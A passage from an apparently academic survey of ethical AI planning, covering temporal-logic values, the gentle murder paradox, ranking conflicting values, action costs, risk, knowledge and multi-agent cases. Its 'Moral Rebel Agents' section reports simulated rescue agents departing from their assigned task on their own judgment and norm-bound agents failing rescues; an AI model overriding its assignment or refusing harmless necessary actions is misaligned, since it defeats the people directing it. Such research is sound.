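| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some time t′ ≥ t, and φ is true at every time from t up to, but not including, t′ |

A plan satisfies a value if the formula is true at time 0. (These are the usual definitions. The printed definition of G lacks a negation, so that it means "never", and the printed definition of "until" does not require φ to be true at t itself.)

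The value G ¬*broken arm* rules out breaking a patient's arm and then setting it perfectly, and the model doesn't need to keep a permanent record of the injury. But G ¬*wound* would rule out surgery, as the dont-disturb constraint did. The operator U ("until") can express the order of events. The formula ¬*dosed* U *consent* means that the patient gets no drug before she consents. It also requires her to consent at some point, which may be more than the modeller intended.

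To write the promise about the book, let each step be one day, with Monday as time 0 and Friday as time 4:

returned ∨ X(returned ∨ X(returned ∨ X(returned ∨ X returned)))

This is true if the book is back on any day from Monday to Friday. The simpler formula F *returned* would let the borrower bring it back at Christmas. With a proposition *late* that becomes true on Saturday and stays true, the promise shortens to F(*returned* ∧ ¬*late*). If the borrower may or may not make the promise during the plan, the value is

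G(promise → F(returned ∧ ¬late))

where *promise* is true only at the moment of promising. The plan has to extend to the deadline. If it ends on Wednesday with the book still at home, the formula is false, although the borrower could return the book on Thursday.

The formulas contain propositions but not actions, so "never lie" still needs a proposition about lying. Grandi and colleagues' own example also uses propositions to record what a robot has done. The robot is delivering blood in a hospital when a person blocks its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The propositions are *delayed*, *annoyed* and *dangerous*. The robot's values are G ¬*dangerous* and G ¬*annoyed*, and it wants to reach its destination, preferably without delay. Far from the theatre, asking satisfies both values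 but makes the robot late, while the horn gets it there on time but violates G ¬*annoyed*. Grandi and colleagues choose between such plans by ranking the values in order of priority. No action in the example makes *annoyed* false again, so checking the last state would give the same result as checking every state.

A program can check a temporal formula against a finished plan in polynomial time by starting with the smallest parts of the formula and working outwards. The language is less suited to values that people can satisfy to different degrees. In this language, returning the book on Saturday violates the promise as much as never returning it does.

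### The gentle murder

Some duties apply only to people who have failed in another duty. For example, a borrower who misses the deadline ought to apologise. Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that temporal logic may be unsuitable for real norms, and supports this with a paradox about how such duties interact with permissions and other obligations.

The best-known puzzle about these duties comes from James Forrester. Standard deontic logic, which adds an operator for "it ought to be that" to propositional logic, turns three plausible statements into a contradiction:

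1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.
4. From 2 and 3, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering Jones. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so Smith ought to murder Jones. This contradicts 1.

Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, avoid the contradiction by ranking actions instead of dividing them into right and wrong. The situation calculus is a logic of action in which a "situation" is the sequence of actions taken so far, so situations with different pasts are distinct even if the same facts are true in both. Actions can also have aspects, such as *gently*. The puzzle then needs only two rules: do not murder, and if you murder, do it gently.

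1. Read each rule "if A, do B" as "either don't do A, or do B".
2. Give rank 0 to every action that satisfies all the rules. Here that is anything except murder.
3. Keep only the rules whose condition is incompatible with satisfying all the rules. The rule about gentleness stays, because nobody can murder while obeying both rules.
4. Give rank 1 to every other action that satisfies the rules that remain. Here that is gentle murder.
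5. No rules remain after another round, so any other murder gets rank 2.

An action is obligatory under a condition if it leads to all the best-ranked situations possible under that condition, and to no others. For example, given that Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently. Without that condition, he ought not to murder Jones at all, and the duty to be gentle does not imply a duty to murder.

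Claßen and Delgrande judge a whole plan by adding up the ranks of its actions. They store the total in the state as a number, which an ordinary planner can minimise. The total never falls, so later good deeds cannot cancel a murder. But the ranks 0, 1 and 2 only give an order, and adding them treats them as amounts, so two gentle murders total 2, the same as one brutal murder. Minimising the total also trades the agent's own violations against each other, so the planner would choose a plan in which the agent lies once now over one in which it lies five times later.

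The method also has trouble telling a breach of a rule from an exception to it. Claßen and Delgrande discuss a rule that one ought not to eat with one's hands and another that one ought to eat pizza with one's hands. Eating pizza by hand gets rank 1, like the gentle murder, so the rules imply that one ought not to eat pizza. They acknowledge that this may be undesirable and attribute it to the ranking method, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal. A hospital robot with a rule against cutting people and an exception for surgery could likewise treat every operation as a lesser wrong.

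They use a puzzle from Roderick Chisholm to model duties that depend on the order of actions. In the puzzle, a person ought to help her neighbours, ought to tell them beforehand if she is going to help, and ought not to tell them if she isn't. To apply these rules, the planner needs a fact that records whether the previous action was telling the neighbours. Unlike *lied*, this fact lasts for only one step. Telling and then helping gets rank 0, and telling and then not helping gets rank 2. Every sequence that starts without telling gets rank 1, so helping without telling them first ranks no better than staying at home.

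## When values conflict

The person in Chisholm's example can follow all the rules in only one way, and in some situations there is no way to follow them all. The bystander at the switch had no plan that passed the Asimovian test, and under STRIPS-VFR, the care robot had no permitted way to reach the painkiller. An agent in such a situation still has to do something, even if it only waits.

### What counts as a conflict

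Grandi and colleagues define a moral problem as a triple M = (Ω, γ, s₀). Ω is the agent's set of values, written as formulas of temporal logic. The action theory γ states when each action makes a proposition true or false, and s₀ is the starting state. Let Sat(Ω, π) be the set of values that plan π satisfies. The problem is a moral conflict if

there is no plan π, of any length, with Sat(Ω, π) = Ω

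The word "moral" is used loosely here, since a clash between two trivial values, such as keeping doors shut and saving time, also counts.

Values can conflict because of the starting state, the way actions work, or the values themselves. If two patients are in pain and the ward has one dose left, the conflict comes from the starting state, and a second dose would end it. If a robot must give a new dose but must never have the medicine cabinet open, and every dose comes from the cabinet, the values conflict whatever the starting state. Grandi and colleagues call this a physical conflict, because it follows from the values and the action theory alone. Better equipment could resolve it. A logical conflict follows from the values alone, so only changing them could resolve it. For example, one value might require the cabinet to be open at some time while another requires it never to be open.

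In *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*, Morgan and Wyner instead say that a conflict arises when no single action respects all the agent's values. This definition and the one based on plans can give different results. If the robot's values are that the pain ends and that the cabinet is locked at the end, the plan [unlock, give, lock] satisfies both. Unlocking the cabinet, judged alone, does not respect the second value. With one dose and two patients, giving the dose to either patient may look harmless as a single action, but no plan relieves both. The definition based on plans seems better for a planner because it excludes conflicts that two more steps would remove.

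### Finding the source

The following case has seven values and few enough plans to list. A patient is in pain at night, and the robot cannot unlock the medicine cabinet. It can get the drug in three ways:

trick = ⟨{pain}, ∅, {dosed, lied}, {pain}⟩

force = ⟨{pain}, ∅, {dosed, damaged, open}, {pain}⟩

borrow = ⟨{pain}, ∅, {dosed, taken, woken, late}, {pain}⟩

The robot can trick the pharmacist by falsely saying that a doctor has approved the drug. It can force open the cabinet, which damages the door and leaves the drugs accessible to anyone. Or it can take another patient's supply without permission, which wakes that patient and makes the robot late for its round. One of the robot's values is that the pain ends, F ¬*pain*. Each of the other six is that one of the bad side effects never occurs, such as G ¬*lied*.

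| Option | Values violated | Values satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| wait | the pain ends | 6 |
| trick | no lie | 6 |
| force | no damage, cabinet never open | 5 |
| borrow | nothing taken, nobody woken, not late | 4 |

Every option violates something, so this is a moral conflict. Grandi and colleagues suggest that an agent might respond by "temporarily" forgetting some values until one plan can satisfy the rest. They call the reduced problem a contraction. Every plan produces one, because the values it satisfies are obviously satisfiable together, so the agent needs a way to find contractions that give up as little as possible. Grandi and colleagues define two kinds:

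- A contraction with values Ω′ is *qual-minimal* if no other contraction keeps everything in Ω′ and something more.
- It is *quant-minimal* if no other contraction keeps a larger number of values.

All four options in the table yield qual-minimal contractions, because no option's violations include all of another's. Only waiting and tricking the pharmacist yield quant-minimal ones. A plain count therefore ranks leaving the patient in pain equal to telling one lie, and both above the other two options.

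Although the qual-minimal contractions don't determine which plan to choose, they help identify the values that conflict. A value that belongs to every qual-minimal contraction has no part in the conflict. If the robot also valued keeping the patient's records private, which all four options do, nobody would need to reconsider that value. Each of the original seven values is missing from at least one contraction, and each belongs to some minimal group of values that no plan can satisfy together. In one such group, the values are that the pain ends, nobody lies, the cabinet never stands open and nobody takes another patient's drug. If the modeller drops any one of these four, some plan satisfies the other three. The case contains six such groups, which differ in the side effects of *force* and *borrow* that they rule out.

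Testing for a conflict is PSPACE-complete, since it means determining whether a planning problem with all the values as its goal has a solution. Checking whether a set of values is a qual-minimal contraction is also PSPACE-complete. A program first checks that some plan satisfies the whole set. It then adds each missing value in turn and checks that no plan satisfies the enlarged set. It doesn't need to try adding several values at once, because any plan that satisfied the larger set would also satisfy the set with just one of those values added.

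### Ranking sets of values

To choose between minimal contractions, Grandi and colleagues divide the values into levels Ω₁, …, Ωₘ in order of priority. A planner compares two plans at the first level and moves to the next only if they are equal there. This is called lexicographic ranking because words in a dictionary follow the same rule. In the care robot's case, let the levels be:

1. the pain ends
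2. no lie
3. no damage, cabinet never open, nothing taken
4. nobody woken, not late

Level 1 eliminates waiting and level 2 eliminates the trick. At level 3 the result depends on which of two orderings the planner uses. The quantitative ordering counts satisfied values, so it ranks *borrow*, which satisfies two of the three values at this level, above *force*, which satisfies one. The qualitative ordering ranks one plan above another only if it satisfies every value the other does at that level and at least one more. Forcing the cabinet satisfies only "nothing taken" and borrowing satisfies only the other two values, so neither plan ranks above the other and both remain. Level 4 does not affect either result.

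Comparing two finished plans takes polynomial time, but checking that no plan up to a given length is better is PSPACE-complete. The result of a comparison is easy to explain because a single level always decides it. For example, a user can learn that the robot rejected the trick because of the lie.

Grandi and colleagues also let an agent's desires compete with its values. A number μ, the agent's "degree of morality", sets where its desires rank among its values. Their blood-delivery robot ranks avoiding danger first and avoiding annoyance second. With μ = 3, its desire for a prompt delivery comes last, so it asks the person in its way to move. With μ = 2, the desire comes before avoiding annoyance, so the robot sounds its horn. Near the operating theatre, where the horn is dangerous, it asks in both cases. With μ = 1, it would sound the horn even there, so they restrict μ to 2 or 3 for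 this robot.

The name is misleading in the paper's own example of lowering μ for an urgent delivery of blood to a patient in surgery. The patient's need is a moral reason, not a desire of the robot's. Adding a value for the patient's survival would represent the urgency without making the robot "less moral".

### Comparing the worst violations

An unmanned aircraft that may have to leave the runway cannot always avoid every harm. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, present an agent that chooses the most ethical plan available. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain that the system, called ETHAN, assumes ordinary operation is already ethical and reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances. In those circumstances, a planner supplies candidate plans, each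 annotated with the principles it would violate, and the agent ranks them using a policy for that context.

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides, states the ordering. The modeller ranks ethical concerns by seriousness, for example with killing worse than stealing and stealing worse than lying. Plan P₁ is worse than P₂ if one of these conditions holds:

- P₁ violates a concern and P₂ violates none.
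- The worst concern that only P₁ violates is more serious than the worst that only P₂ violates.
- Those two concerns are equally serious, but P₁ violates more concerns in total.

In one scenario, an agent steering an aircraft can turn left, turn right or continue. Either turn would damage the aircraft, so that damage does not affect the comparison between them. The agent turns left, which also damages airport hardware, because turning right would risk hitting people and continuing would risk a collision with a manned aircraft.

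With the same ranking of concerns as before, the care robot would force the cabinet. It would reject the trick because lying is more serious than any violation in the other two plans. The worst violations in *force* and *borrow* are equally serious, but *force* has two violations in total and *borrow* has three. The quantitative lexicographic ordering gave the opposite result because it never reached the two minor violations.

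Ignoring the violations that two plans share and then counting all the rest can make the ordering of plans circular. Suppose the robot had three other plans and making noise were as minor a violation as waking someone.

| Plan | Level-3 violations | Minor violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | taken | woken, late, noise | 4 |
| B | taken, open | none | 2 |
| C | damaged | woken, late | 3 |

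A is better than B, because both take the drug and the open cabinet is more serious than A's minor violations. B is better than C, because their worst violations are equally serious and B has fewer in total. But C is better than A for the same reason. Therefore no plan is the least unethical, and the agent's choice could depend on the order in which it compares them. Counting violations at the most serious level first, and going down a level only after a tie, removes the cycle and selects C. It also turns the rule into the quantitative ordering of Grandi and colleagues.

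ETHAN is attractive because its designers can verify its choices by model checking, which explores every possible case in a finite model. For the aircraft, Dennis describes a check that tried all combinations of violated concerns and confirmed that the agent always selected the least unethical plan. A second check confirmed that the agent landed on a road only if no field was available. Dennis and colleagues qualify the result with the words "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner fails to annotate a plan with a risk to people, the agent may choose that plan and still satisfy the verified property. Nallur adds that the method assumes the designers have foreseen the context in which the agent operates.

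### Adding up the costs

The other common approach gives each violation a number and minimises the sum. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, 2021) proposes ethical rules that express preferences among morally relevant features of plans, such as dishonesty. A program compiles the rules into soft goals, which a planner tries to achieve but may give up. Jedwabny developed the notation, an extension of PDDL called PDDL-Ethical, in a 2022 thesis.

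Zhong and colleagues use PDDL-Ethical in their Principles2Plan system. A user gives each ethical feature a significance level from 1 to 5, and the system translates the result into ordinary PDDL with action costs. A standard planner, Fast Downward, then looks for a plan that reaches the goal at a low total cost. The user sees this plan beside the one the planner would have produced without the ethical rules.

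Suppose that each violation costs its significance level, with 5 for a lie, 3 for each violation at level 3, and 2 for waking someone or being late. Ending the pain is the goal, so waiting is not an option. The costs are:

- trick: 5
- force: 3 + 3 = 6
- borrow: 3 + 2 + 2 = 7

The most efficient plan is to lie to the pharmacist, which both rankings ruled out. In Wyner and colleagues' value filter, if all six side effects fall below the robot's standards, Definition 4 forbids all three actions, so the patient stays in pain even though *pain* is also unacceptable.

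| Method | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Value filter | no plan | every action adds something unacceptable |
| Lexicographic, qualitative | force or borrow | neither satisfies all that the other does at level 3 |
| Lexicographic, quantitative | borrow | one violation at level 3 against two |
| Worst violation | force | two violations in total against three |
| Action costs | trick | 5 against 6 and 7 |

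Costs can reproduce the quantitative lexicographic ordering if a single violation at any level costs more than all possible lower-level violations combined. Here, costs of 1, 3 and 12 are enough, giving totals of 12 for *trick*, 6 for *force* and 5 for *borrow*. But a scale that stops at 5 cannot express this ordering if the levels themselves serve as costs.

A modeller can also combine numerical values with a ban. Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020), in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, consider a self-driving car taking passengers to hospital. Arriving is worth 10, using the fast highway 5, a fine −6 and a lie −2. The side road therefore scores 10. The highway scores 9 if the car identifies itself honestly at the toll and pays a fine, and 13 if it gives a false identity. A ban on lying excludes the last option, so the car takes the side road. The same ban would make the care robot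 force the cabinet open.

All of these results depend on how the modeller divides up the facts. If one proposition, *broken*, replaces *damaged* and *open* and has the same rank and cost as each of them, forcing the cabinet violates only one value and costs 3. The quantitative lexicographic ordering, the worst-violation rule and the cost method then all select *force*, although nothing about the cabinet has changed. With costs, the modeller can correct this by setting the cost of *broken* to 6. The two rankings cannot be adjusted this way because they only count violations. Dennis and Fisher point out that nobody has a clear account of what makes a suitable ethical feature. ETHAN lists collisions with people and with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety.

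Choosing between the methods is partly a moral choice. Suppose that borrowing the drug wakes fifty patients, and that waking each one violates a separate value. The lexicographic ranking still puts this plan above one that involves a single lie, whereas adding up costs does not. Adding up costs seems more sensible for disturbances and small lies, but it is dangerous for killing, since enough saved minutes would outweigh a death. Banning a few grave acts and assigning costs to everything else avoids the worst results of both methods, but it brings back the possibility that no plan is permissible.

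### An agent that keeps its assignment

Values can also conflict with an agent's assigned task. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) test what happens when an agent may depart from its task for moral reasons.

In their simulation, a rescue vehicle has orders to save one particular victim and may come across others on the way. It can carry two people at a time to a safe haven. Some squares are hazardous, and entering one violates a norm. All the agents use the same planner, which breaks tasks into smaller ones, but they differ in when they may change the plan during the mission. An agent that considers a diversion calculates the utility of the state s′ in which it has just picked up the additional victim:

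U(s′) = 100 · rescued + 50 · carrying − 100 · dead − hazard exposure − time

The utilitarian agent diverts if U(s′) is greater than the utility of the current state, U(s). The deontic agent never diverts to other victims but avoids hazards. The utilitarian-deontic agent combines the two rules. The "dutiful" agent adds a commitment to the assigned victim and diverts to another victim v′ only if

Allowed(s, v′) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v′) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

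*Allowed* means the diversion violates no norm, and *CanStillSucceed* means the agent could still reach the assigned victim in time. The rule resembles a lexicographic ranking that puts both the norm and the assignment ahead of any gain in utility. The dutiful agent also makes at most one such diversion per mission.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares. A victim died after 45 time units without rescue, and agents considered diverting only to victims within five squares. An ordinary move took one time unit. Entering a hazardous square took six time units in the first condition but only one in the second, where breaking the norm therefore did not slow the agent. The table gives the results for the second condition.

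| Agent | Diverts to others | Avoids hazards | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | only if the assignment stays feasible | yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued 1.540 victims on average and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.361. Neither entered a hazardous square. When crossing hazards took extra time, the amoral agent saved its assigned victim in 72.6% of the missions, compared with 81.3% for the deontic agent and 81.2% for the dutiful one. The amoral agent's shorter routes through hazards often took longer than a detour.

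The dutiful agent rescued more people than the utilitarian-deontic agent, which had one restriction fewer. This is odd, because any mission open to the dutiful agent was also open to the other, so a good maximiser would have done at least as well. The utility rule probably explains the result, because it considers only the next pickup. Collecting someone five steps away adds 50 and subtracts about 5, so the rule favours the diversion. If the assigned victim later dies because of the delay, U(s′) does not include that loss of 100. The commitment rule partly compensates for this omission. The experiment therefore shows that protecting a commitment helps a short-sighted agent, but leaves open whether it would help one that compared whole plans.

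Following the norm also led to failed missions. The amoral agent never failed, because 45 time units are enough to reach any victim on a grid of this size if hazards cause no delay. The two agents that kept to their assignment and avoided hazards failed in almost a fifth of the missions. Hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so many of the people they failed to save may have been inside one. Those agents prioritized avoiding a hazardous square over saving a life, even when crossing it had no downside.

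### What the losing value is still owed

If the care robot borrows the drug, the other patient wakes up and finds her supply gone. Even if the ranking was right, her claim doesn't seem to have disappeared. Philosophers call what remains of it a moral residue or remainder.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams gave the classic argument that an obligation can still apply when a person acts on a conflicting one. He thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. A person who decides that one of two conflicting beliefs is false gives it up and has nothing to regret about it, but a desire he does not act on can survive as regret for what he missed. Williams's example is Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon may be horrified by what he did and still be certain that he chose the better course. Williams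 concluded that the "ought" Agamemnon did not act on still applied. To avoid a contradiction, Williams rejected the principle that someone who ought to do *a* and ought to do *b* ought to do both.

Terrance McConnell and other critics reply that painful feelings do not prove that a person has failed to meet an obligation. A careful driver who kills a child running into the road will feel terrible, and people would think less of her if she didn't, but she has done nothing wrong. Agamemnon's horror could likewise be appropriate even if only one obligation applied to him in the end.

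The reply weakens the argument from feelings, which has little application to a planner anyway, but it does not remove the practical side of the residue. The robot should replace the borrowed drug and explain to the patient what happened, whether or not it violated an obligation by taking it. It has the information it needs, because the values a plan leaves unsatisfied are Ω \ Sat(Ω, π). For *borrow*, these are the values against taking the drug, waking the patient and being late, and a total cost of 7 would not be enough to identify them.

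A list of unsatisfied values still gives the planner no reason to make amends. Once the robot has taken the drug, G ¬*taken* is false whatever it does next, so a plan that replaces the drug satisfies that value no better than one that doesn't. Forgetting the value only temporarily does not help either. If *taken* is still true when the robot next makes a plan, every new plan violates the value from the start. The modeller has to add a separate value for the aftermath:

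G(taken → F replaced)

This requires the robot to replace the drug at some point after taking it. Taking the drug still counts against the plan even if the robot replaces it, because G ¬*taken* stays in the list.

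## Risk, ignorance and other people's choices

Classical planning assumes that outcomes are certain, that the agent has full knowledge, and that there is only one agent. The care robot, for example, knows exactly what will follow when it borrows another patient's drug. These assumptions leave out whether a risk was worth taking, whether the agent should have known better, and how people may share the burdens of a plan.

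### Defending a gamble

A planner can represent chance by replacing the successor function with probabilities. In a Markov decision process, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The solution is a policy, which specifies an action for each state and time step. A policy can lead to many histories, so it has no single final state to evaluate morally. If do-no-harm had to hold in every history, a robot could never give a drug with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal reaction.

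One common way to handle risk is to maximise expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Another is to forbid an action only if its chance of breaking a rule exceeds some limit. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) argue that expected utility needs one scale for everything from apples to holidays, and that a limit that rises with the benefits of the action turns into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. They instead implement hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Before acting, the agent considers each possible outcome and checks whether its choice would still be defensible if that outcome occurred.

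For every history h of every policy π, the program generates an argument that π was the right choice even though it led to h. An argument for another policy π′ with history h′ attacks this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did h turn out worse than h′ according to some moral theory?
- Did π have worse prospects than π′ according to the same theory?

The non-acceptability of a policy is the total probability of the outcomes that face an attack. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest total.

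*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. Suppose a successful drug is worth 100, the beauty product 1 and failed research 0.

| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty product | product | 1 | yes, research could have saved lives and had better prospects |
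| Research | drug | 0.5 | no |
| Research | no drug | 0.5 | no, the product would have been better but had worse prospects |

The beauty product has a non-acceptability of 1 and the research has 0, so the company should do the research. It can defend that choice even if the research fails.

Expected utility gives the same answer, 50 against 1. The two methods always agree if there is only one theory and it uses a single numerical scale. The policy with the highest expected utility never faces an attack, because no other policy had better prospects. Every other policy does face an attack, because it has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the policy with the highest expected utility. With a single scale, retrospection therefore explains a choice without changing it, and it still needs the common scale that Hansson objects to.

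### Several theories at once

The procedure can reach different results when it combines theories. Kolker and colleagues first tried it on a university library's software. A student is revising at the last minute, and the software has access to other students' records, which show that they all borrowed the same book. Recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but there is a 5% chance that the others find out their data was used. If passing is worth 1 and discovery −1, the software recommends the book. If discovery is worth −5, it narrowly decides against it, because the expected utility is 0.29 for recommending the book and 0.30 for not recommending it.

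They then counted only the student's passing and added a ban on misusing data. The ban attacks every outcome of recommending the book. Saying nothing is attacked only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the software says nothing. This result was guaranteed, because an action that is certain to break a rule has a non-acceptability of at least 1, and a single competing theory can never give the alternative more than 1.

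The same thing happens in the main example of the 2025 paper. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is two hours away, and each hour of waiting carries a 60% risk of death, so he has a 16% chance of surviving the wait. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. One theory assigns −10 to each death, and another forbids stealing. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 1, so Hal waits, although stealing would lead to fewer deaths on average (0.5 instead of 0.84). The paper's figure of 1 for stealing counts each outcome once per theory, but the printed formula counts every attack on an outcome separately, which would give 3.

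The modeller can also rank the theories. An attack then fails if the policy under attack has better prospects according to a higher-ranked theory. If the theory about deaths ranks first, the ban no longer counts against stealing.

Kolker and colleagues' planner first searches for policies that no other policy beats. For each state and time step, it stores a set of possible expected results, each with one entry per theory. An entry can be a number, such as expected utility, or a truth value, such as whether there is any chance of theft. The planner discards a result if another is at least as good in every entry and better in one. It then traces all the histories of the remaining policies and compares them by retrospection.

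The planner can also pursue an ordinary goal within a budget. Without a budget, a program that invests a company's money ethically might give to charity until the company went bankrupt. Because the number of histories can grow exponentially, Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

Their experiments use a longer version of Hal's case, with a delivery after 200 minutes and a decision every 10 minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin and a 20% chance of being caught on the way to Carla's house. After a theft, Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Hal can leave her money, and the larger of two sums has a 70% chance of covering the cost. The problem has 286 combinations of state and time. Without a budget, the planner found eight undominated policies in each run and took 44 to 59 milliseconds.

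| Theories | Hal's policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal rank | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | steal | 0 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing | steal | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing without compensation | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. Their definitions rule this out, because stealing gives Hal his best prospects and so the theory about his welfare never attacks stealing. The number instead fits the risk to Carla. Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Carla then dies in the remaining 18 steps with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85. Multiplying the two gives 0.109. This also explains why the total drops to 0 when Hal's welfare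 ranks first.

The ban on stealing adds 0.128, which is the probability that the theft takes place. The milder ban adds 30% of that, for the cases in which the money falls short. (The paper lists Carla's welfare at a lower rank in that last run, but the total of 0.147 fits only equal ranks.)

The ban stopped Hal in the two-hour version but doesn't stop him here. He now usually dies or gets caught before he can steal anything, so the ban counts against few of the outcomes. This is an odd way for a ban to work, because being likely to fail doesn't give a burglar more right to try.

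Non-acceptability also does not reflect how much a choice improves anyone's prospects. Suppose Hal is certain to die if he waits, while stealing gives him a 1% chance of living and Carla a 50% chance of dying. With their welfare ranked equally, waiting has a non-acceptability of 1, because in every outcome Hal could complain that he missed a chance to live. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 0.5, so the planner chooses it. Under a single theory that counted both lives, he should wait, since stealing leads to 1.49 deaths on average and waiting leads to one.

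### What the agent knows

In STRIPS, the patient has no allergy if *allergic* is not in the state, so the model cannot represent a robot that has never checked. Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, use a logic that separates what is true from what the agent knows. It adds a relation K(s′, s), which means that an agent in situation s considers s′ a possible alternative. Then

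Knows(φ, s) if and only if φ is true in every s′ for which K(s′, s)

A robot that has not checked whether a patient has an allergy considers it possible that she has one and possible that she doesn't, so it knows neither *allergic* nor its negation. Reading her chart rules out one group of situations. As *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains, sensing actions of this kind change the agent's knowledge but not the external world.

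In Pagnucco and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian ahead. It can drive straight on and kill that person, or swerve into a side road where two people it has not detected are crossing. It can also look left first. Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the side road being empty and to two people crossing it, and that looking takes no time. Driving straight on and swerving without looking each lead to one expected death. If the car looks first and swerves only when the road is empty, the expected number falls to 0.5.

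A sensible test of blame has to consider what the agent could have found out as well as what it knew. A rule that forbade only actions the agent knew to be harmful would let the car swerve without looking, because the car doesn't know that anyone is there. It would also give the car a reason not to look, since finding the two pedestrians would take away an option. The car may be blameless for the two deaths only if it had no way to look left. Because looking is an ordinary action in this logic, a planner can compare plans with and without it.

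The moral tests of Lindner and colleagues don't make this distinction. If the care robot gives an allergic patient the painkiller and causes a rash, do-no-harm forbids the plan because the rash would not have occurred without the robot's action, even if no chart or test could have revealed the allergy. That may be the right verdict on the act, but it doesn't determine whether anyone is to blame.

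Lying also depends on knowledge. The earlier operators *sayTruly* and *sayFalsely* differed only in whether the medicine cabinet was in fact locked. If somebody has opened the cabinet without the robot's noticing, the robot makes an honest mistake when it says that the cabinet is locked, but the model treats this as a lie. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) writes knowledge as Know(agt, φ, s), so that different agents can know different things. With this notation, a better precondition for lying about the cabinet is

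Know(robot, ¬locked, s)

The notation can also distinguish handing a patient a pill from hiding it in her soup, because Know(patient, dosed, s) is true only in the first case.

However, the logic requires knowledge to be true, so it cannot represent a false belief. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the cabinet is open and tells a patient that it is locked, in order to mislead her. The statement is true, and the robot does not *know* that the cabinet is open, so the precondition for lying fails even though the robot tried to deceive her. A full account of lying needs a separate relation for belief, to represent both what the speaker thinks and what the speaker wants the listener to think.

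### Other people's actions

Exogenous events are better for modelling a trolley than a person, who may or may not act. In an AATS, the kind of transition system that AATS+V builds on, the next state depends on a joint action ⟨α₁, …, αₙ⟩, with one action for each agent. "Joint" means only that the agents act at the same time. They need not coordinate or share a purpose.

An agent that controls only one part of a joint action has to allow for what the others may do. In earlier work, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had the agent pick the joint action it wanted and then argue that the others would play their parts, which required assumptions about the others' values. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2017) instead has the agent consider all the joint actions that contain its own action and weigh them by probability, using only its own values.

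Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Gains and losses are measured relative to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. A player who cares only about their own money should defect whatever the other does. A player might instead value the other's money half as much as their own.

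| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 |
| Player defects | 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected utility of 1 + 2p and defecting has 3.5p, so cooperating is better when p is below two-thirds. A parent might cooperate in this way with a child who will probably defect, accepting a small loss so that the child gains more. If the player would also feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator, and gives this guilt a weight of 1, the expected utility of defecting falls to 2.5p and cooperating is better for every p.

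Guilt of this kind depends on both players' actions, so a rating of either action alone could not represent it. The same is true of equality. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also model the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An offer of less than half demotes equality only if the other player accepts it. The model can therefore represent the view about Ann's and Ben's bonuses that the value filter could not.

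### Cooperation when one side pays

Wyner and colleagues' test for cooperation requires every proposition along the way and at the end to be acceptable to both agents. They acknowledge that the test needs more detailed discussion. Suppose Ann and Ben have to cover a week of night shifts. The proposition *ann nights* means that Ann has worked nights, and *ben nights* means that Ben has.

| Plan | Propositions added |
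|---|---|
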